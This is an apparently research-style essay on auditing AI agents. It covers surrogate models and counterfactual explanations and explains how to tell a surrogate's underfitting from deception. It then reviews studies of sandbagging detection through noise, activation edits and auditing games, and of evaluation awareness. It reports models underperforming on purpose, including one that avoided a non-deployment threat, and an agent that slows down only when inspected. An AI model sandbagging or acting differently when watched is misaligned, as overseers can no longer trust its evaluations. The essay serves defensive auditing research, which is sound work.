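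Cherry-picked explanations are hard to detect. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that state what change would have reversed a decision. In one test, the provider claims to choose the explanation that changes the fewest features, but secretly avoids any that involve sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first 10 cases found nothing wrong. In 8 of the first 100, the provider had passed over an explanation that changed fewer features. At that rate, a random sample of 10 would miss the practice 43% of the time.

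Even an auditor who can reproduce every published explanation does not know which alternatives the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend using standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect selection afterwards. For a surrogate, this would mean fixing the model class, features, data and selection rule before anyone sees the fitted models.

An independent auditor can often expose a flattering choice by fitting new surrogates to the same data, because the data already contain the behaviour that the company left out. But if the teacher's concealed behaviour appears only under a condition missing from the data, even an honestly fitted surrogate cannot be relied on to show it. The auditor then needs new states that include the condition, or evidence from inside the network.

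## Telling underfitting from deception

A surrogate that fails under perturbation may simply be a poor copy of its teacher. Research on distilling image classifiers shows that poor copies are common even in favourable conditions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a student with its teacher's weights would match it perfectly. On a realistic task, the students still disagreed with their teachers on more than a fifth of test images.

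### Why students fail to match their teachers

Each student learned from the probabilities its teacher gave to every class, which carry more information than the top choice alone. Stanton and colleagues then measured how often student and teacher chose the same class, which is the equivalent of action agreement for classifiers.

Distillation worked on an easy task. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and it was about 85% accurate. The student learned from the teacher's answers on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters, and agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time. It must therefore have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

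The harder task used ResNet-56, a deeper network, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80% even after the researchers added many synthetic images. With less data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been copying the teacher exactly.

The student and teacher had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't be the main cause. When the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, using larger students also made very little difference. Results were similar with another type of network, with a larger image collection, and with film reviews.

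Stanton and colleagues next tried many ways of altering the training images, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. The best reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. To check whether reusing the teacher's own training images caused the problem, they trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and students on the same half, the other half or both. The best agreement was about 85%. More or different data helped a little, but not enough to explain most of the gap.

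The remaining possible explanation was optimisation, the process of finding good weights. When the researchers combined several kinds of image alteration, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched the teacher on only 60% of the images used to fit the student. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, a smaller network, agreement on the fitting data was 79% after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000.

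They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution, but at 0.375 agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect solution therefore existed, and the fitting procedure could reach it when started nearby but not from the usual random start. Decision trees can have a similar problem. On the XOR task, VIPER failed to find a good tree of the permitted depth.

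Two classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of images, even if neither learned from the other. As a control for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained some students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. An auditor could run the same control on a policy by fitting a second surrogate to a separately trained network. If both surrogates match the original network equally well, the score mostly reflects what any competent agent would do.

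Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of data and again found that agreement never reached 100%. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, they found that students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more accuracy from distillation. The gains were largest when data were scarce. Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of CIFAR-100, and from 74% to 77% with the full set.

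A readable surrogate of a policy faces the same obstacles as these students, and it usually has far less capacity than its teacher. Imperfect agreement is therefore normal, even when the teacher isn't deceptive.

### Tests for a surrogate that fails

Suppose a decision tree trained to imitate a cart-pole policy agrees with that policy in 98% of the states used to fit the tree, but in only 60% of states where the pole leans eight degrees. Five tests, done in order, can narrow down the cause of this drop.

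The easiest check is to measure agreement on the fitting data. If that had been 62% instead of 98%, the tree would be underfitting and the perturbation would have made little difference. This would not rule out deception by the teacher, because a surrogate that gets 38% of ordinary decisions wrong could miss a concealed behaviour among them. Comparing fidelity across kinds of state, as the fairness audits do, can also show where the surrogate fits poorly.

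The auditor can then enlarge the surrogate and refit it to the same data. If a deeper tree reaches 95% at eight degrees, the original tree was too small. The 2% of ordinary states that the original tree got wrong may have contained the details that matter at steeper angles. If size makes no difference, the features or the fitting procedure may still be at fault. The auditor can check the procedure by generating actions from a known tree of the same size and seeing whether the procedure recovers that tree. An improvement with size does not show that the teacher is harmless, since a harmful rule may also require a larger tree.

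Adding data from the perturbed region tests for a coverage gap. The teacher labels several thousand states near eight degrees. The auditor adds half of them to the training set, refits the tree, and measures agreement on the other half. If agreement rises to 97%, the tree could represent the teacher's behaviour there and lacked only the examples.

A match between the refitted tree and the teacher doesn't rule out deception, because the tree may have gained a branch that describes a concealed behaviour. The auditor has to read the new branch to find out what it does. If agreement stays low, the tree may be too small to cover both regions, it may lack a feature, or the teacher may be erratic. The auditor should also recheck ordinary states, because Stanton and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar images could make a student harder to fit.

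The next test is to examine the teacher's behaviour in the perturbed region. If the teacher balances the pole without trouble, only the tree has failed, as in toy Pong. But the teacher may also act erratically, pushing right at 8.0 degrees, left at 8.1 and right again at 8.2 with no benefit from the changes, because a network trained almost entirely on upright poles has had little chance to learn what to do at eight degrees.

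Repeating the same state shows how much of the variation is random, and adding matched noise to an ordinary agent, as in SAD-RL, shows how much disagreement that randomness can cause. The auditor can also train more networks from different random starts. If they all handle upright poles well but make different mistakes at eight degrees, lack of experience is a likely cause. If the teacher instead switches to an organised behaviour, such as always driving the cart to the same end of the track, the auditor needs to find out what triggers it.

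The last test is whether the change depends on features relevant to the task or on signs of being observed. For example, inspectors visit two imaginary warehouse robots only when the floor is wet, and they connect their software to each robot when they arrive. The table gives each robot's speed in metres per second.

| Floor | Inspection software | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Off | 2.0 | 2.0 |
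| Wet | On | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wet | Off | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Dry | On | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Ordinary records contain only the first two rows, where the robots behave identically. A surrogate that checks the floor and one that checks the software would both have perfect fidelity on those records. The last two rows distinguish the two explanations because Robot A slows down for wet floors and Robot B slows down for inspections.

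Robot A's results suggest that it follows an ordinary safety rule, though it may still respond to a sign of observation that the auditor did not vary. Robot B's results show that its behaviour in inspections is a poor guide to its behaviour at other times, but they don't establish why. The software might slow the robot's computer, or training may have rewarded slow driving whenever the software was connected. To test for deception, the auditor could check whether the robot still slows down when the inspectors already have a full record of its speed.

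### How much a failure should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should matter:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result if deceptive) / P(result if not deceptive)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1% of agents are deceptive. A surrogate fails under perturbation for 60% of deceptive agents and 30% of the others. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are deceptive and 60 of their surrogates fail. Of the other 9,900 agents, 2,970 have surrogates that fail. The probability that an agent is deceptive, given that its surrogate failed, is

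60 / (60 + 2,970) ≈ 2%

The failure doubles the estimate, but 98% of such agents are still not deceptive.

Now suppose a more specific test, such as switching the inspection software on and off, gives a positive result for 50% of deceptive agents and 1% of the others. Starting again from 1%, the posterior is

50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

The specific test detects fewer deceptive agents than the surrogate's failure does, but a positive result is much stronger evidence of deception because the test rarely gives a false alarm. If the surrogate fails and the test is positive, the probability that the agent is deceptive rises to about 50%, assuming the two results are independent among deceptive agents and among non-deceptive ones. A negative test result alone lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.5%, because the test misses half of the deceptive agents.

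The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the rate were 5% instead of 1%, a positive result on the specific test would imply only about a 9% probability of deception. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1% would require testing about 300 honest agents with no false alarms. In practice, finding agents known to be honest may be the hardest part.

### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

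Poor performance on unfamiliar states usually suggests a lack of skill, but an agent can also perform badly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging when a language model does it in an evaluation, and in several studies they have tried to expose it by perturbing the model.

In 2024, Tice, Kreer and colleagues, in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights. They expected small amounts of noise to disrupt the mechanism that holds performance down before destroying the underlying ability. For each model, they tried increasing amounts of noise with five random patterns and calculated

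improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

Most of the sandbagging models were instructed to answer badly, and others were trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones. A classifier using only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models it had not been trained on.

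Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large without instructing it to underperform. A note warned that the developers would not deploy the model if it did too well at mathematics. Adding noise raised its accuracy on 30 problems from 66.6% to 100%.

The largest ratios are hard to interpret. A ratio of 10.29 means that the original accuracy was below 10%. Random guessing on questions with four options gives 25%, so noise could more than double such a score just by making the model guess. Even without noise, a score far below chance suggests that the model can identify right answers and avoid them.

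Later work found the method much less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of auditors five models that another team had prepared to fool them, and asked which were sandbagging. The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when they could also train the models.

After the game, the researchers tried adding noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not, with standard deviations of roughly 0.12 and 0.08. If the ratios followed normal distributions, about 48% of sandbagged tasks and 21% of the others would have a ratio above 1.10. If the prior probability of sandbagging were 1%, a ratio above 1.10 would raise it to only about 2.3%.

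One reason for the difference is how the models were made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of about 2 in models that were told to sandbag. The models in the game were trained to sandbag, and one of them imitated the answer probabilities of a weaker model.

Noise can also improve models that are not sandbagging. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried random changes to models' weights, kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by voting. OLMo3-7B, a base model with public training data and no deliberate sandbagging, improved from 78.5% to 85.0% on school mathematics problems. On a number puzzle, it improved from 9.8% to 30.2%, compared with 11.5% for voting without noise.

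Gan and Isola selected from far more perturbations than Tice and colleagues did and combined the best ones, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Part of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format. But the results undermine the assumption that random noise almost never substantially improves an honest model.

Other ordinary models show no such gain. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues found that noise changed a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by less than a percentage point before performance collapsed. Ordinary models therefore differ in how they respond to noise, so an auditor would need to compare the model with similar ones known to be honest.

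### More targeted ways to recover hidden ability

Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues tested, provided the demonstration came from the same task. It also improved some of the benign models, so the method is better at removing underperformance than at showing whether it was deliberate. Demonstrations from other tasks were unreliable. They worked for a model that underperformed on many tasks but hardly at all for one that underperformed only on a hacking test.

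Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, edited activations instead of adding random noise. They ran models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in an honest condition and a sandbagging condition, and averaged the activations at each layer. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that tracked whether the model was sandbagging. They then ran the sandbagging condition again and set the activation along this direction to its honest value at one layer. They scored the result as

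recovery = (edited accuracy − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

The edit's effect depends on the layer where it is made. Later layers can write the sandbagging signal again if the edit comes too early, and the model's answer is already determined if it comes too late. The edit restored performance in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

The first method failed at every layer on models that had also been trained with circuit breaking, which changed their activations across many layers. Tan and colleagues restored these models' performance by inserting attention data stored from a run with a password. Both methods show how sandbagging works in models built to do it, but they start from a condition in which the model is known to answer honestly. An auditor who doesn't know how to make a suspect model answer honestly can't apply them directly.

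Error patterns are another clue because Gan and colleagues found that a deliberately weakened model can make different mistakes from a naturally weaker one. This clue can also mislead. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a model's activations so that it wrote haiku on the wrong topics, then asked three frontier models whether someone had modified the faulty model or it was undertrained.

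All three blamed an ordinary engineering fault when each wrong topic was next to the right one in a list, but when the wrong topics were random, they all rejected undertraining and called the defect deliberate. The researchers had used the same kind of intervention both times. The test was small and qualitative, but it shows that a diagnosis based only on outputs can depend on an incidental pattern in the errors.

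### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model is test-aware when its reasoning or internal state represents a situation as a test. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Such a model could behave like Robot B. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) directly changed test awareness in three open models and measured the effect on their behaviour.

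Researchers first found passages in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the corresponding activations. They then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken that signal. In one model, QwQ-32B, weakening it reduced the share of responses that showed test awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%, while strengthening it raised the share to 57.9%.

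The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Awareness editing did not significantly change how often the models carried out harmful writing requests. On harmful tasks that involved tools, the size and direction of the effect varied with the model and the scenario. Reducing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out the tasks that had realistic details. This is good evidence that test awareness can affect behaviour, because the researchers changed awareness and kept the tasks the same. But editing hundreds of rows of weights may have had other effects.

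Evaluation awareness is hard to measure when a model does not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was declining.

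Asking a model directly whether it is being evaluated may prompt a recognition that was absent during the task. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning. On a standard multiple-choice test, the model added the symbol 99.7% of the time. On one set of harmful requests, it did so 5.0% of the time normally and 94.3% of the time when told in the prompt that the interaction was an evaluation.

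They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten probes and two other families of interpretability methods, but none was reliably better than chance. The methods came from the original model, so they contained no information about what the symbol meant. The symbol is also an imperfect record of recognition, since it appeared in about 15% of ordinary user conversations. Still, the model relied on fairly obvious cues, which should have made the task easier than detecting subtle awareness in a frontier model.

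A model might recognise a perturbation and respond to it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that Olmo3.1-32B could locate noise in its activations with high accuracy, although it rarely reported the noise when asked. This does not establish whether models can also recognise noise in their weights. If they can, a noise test might change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal.

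Researchers who use surrogates should vary possible signs of observation and record what the agent does, whether or not it mentions them. Recognising a test is weak evidence of deception on its own, because a model can recognise one without changing its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on models' answers.

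### Is surrogate failure itself a warning sign?

Tice and colleagues argue that a large improvement under noise is distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. Their argument concerns changes to a model's weights, but one could similarly argue that a surrogate's failure is itself a warning sign.

When a surrogate has been reliable in other tests, its sudden failure is much stronger evidence of deception than the failure of a crude surrogate. If an agent conceals a behaviour and the perturbation triggers it, a surrogate fitted without the trigger will probably fail. Suppose surrogates of the same kind, fitted to comparable honest agents, fail under the same perturbation only 3% of the time instead of 30%. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, a failure would raise the probability of deception from 1% to about 17%.

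Even weak evidence of deception can justify an investigation if missing a deceptive agent would do serious harm. Suppose an investigation always finds deception but uses resources worth 15 units, while missing deception causes a loss of 1,000 units. If the surrogate's failure raises the probability of deception from 1% to 2%, the expected loss from doing nothing rises from 10 units to 20. Investigating is then worthwhile, although the agent is still very unlikely to be deceptive.

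The main objection is that surrogates of honest teachers often fail too. Small trees leave out details, fitting procedures miss good solutions, and networks act erratically in unfamiliar states. An alarm triggered by all these failures would mostly flag weak surrogates and inexperienced agents. It would also miss deceptive policies that are easy to predict, such as the war-game player that always defends.

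None of these studies tests the view directly. A direct test would compare how often surrogates fail for deceptive and honest agents with similar skills, using surrogates of the same class and size and the same perturbations. It would also need to include agents whose deception arose in different ways, because the noise results show that a method can work well on models instructed to underperform and poorly on models trained to do so.
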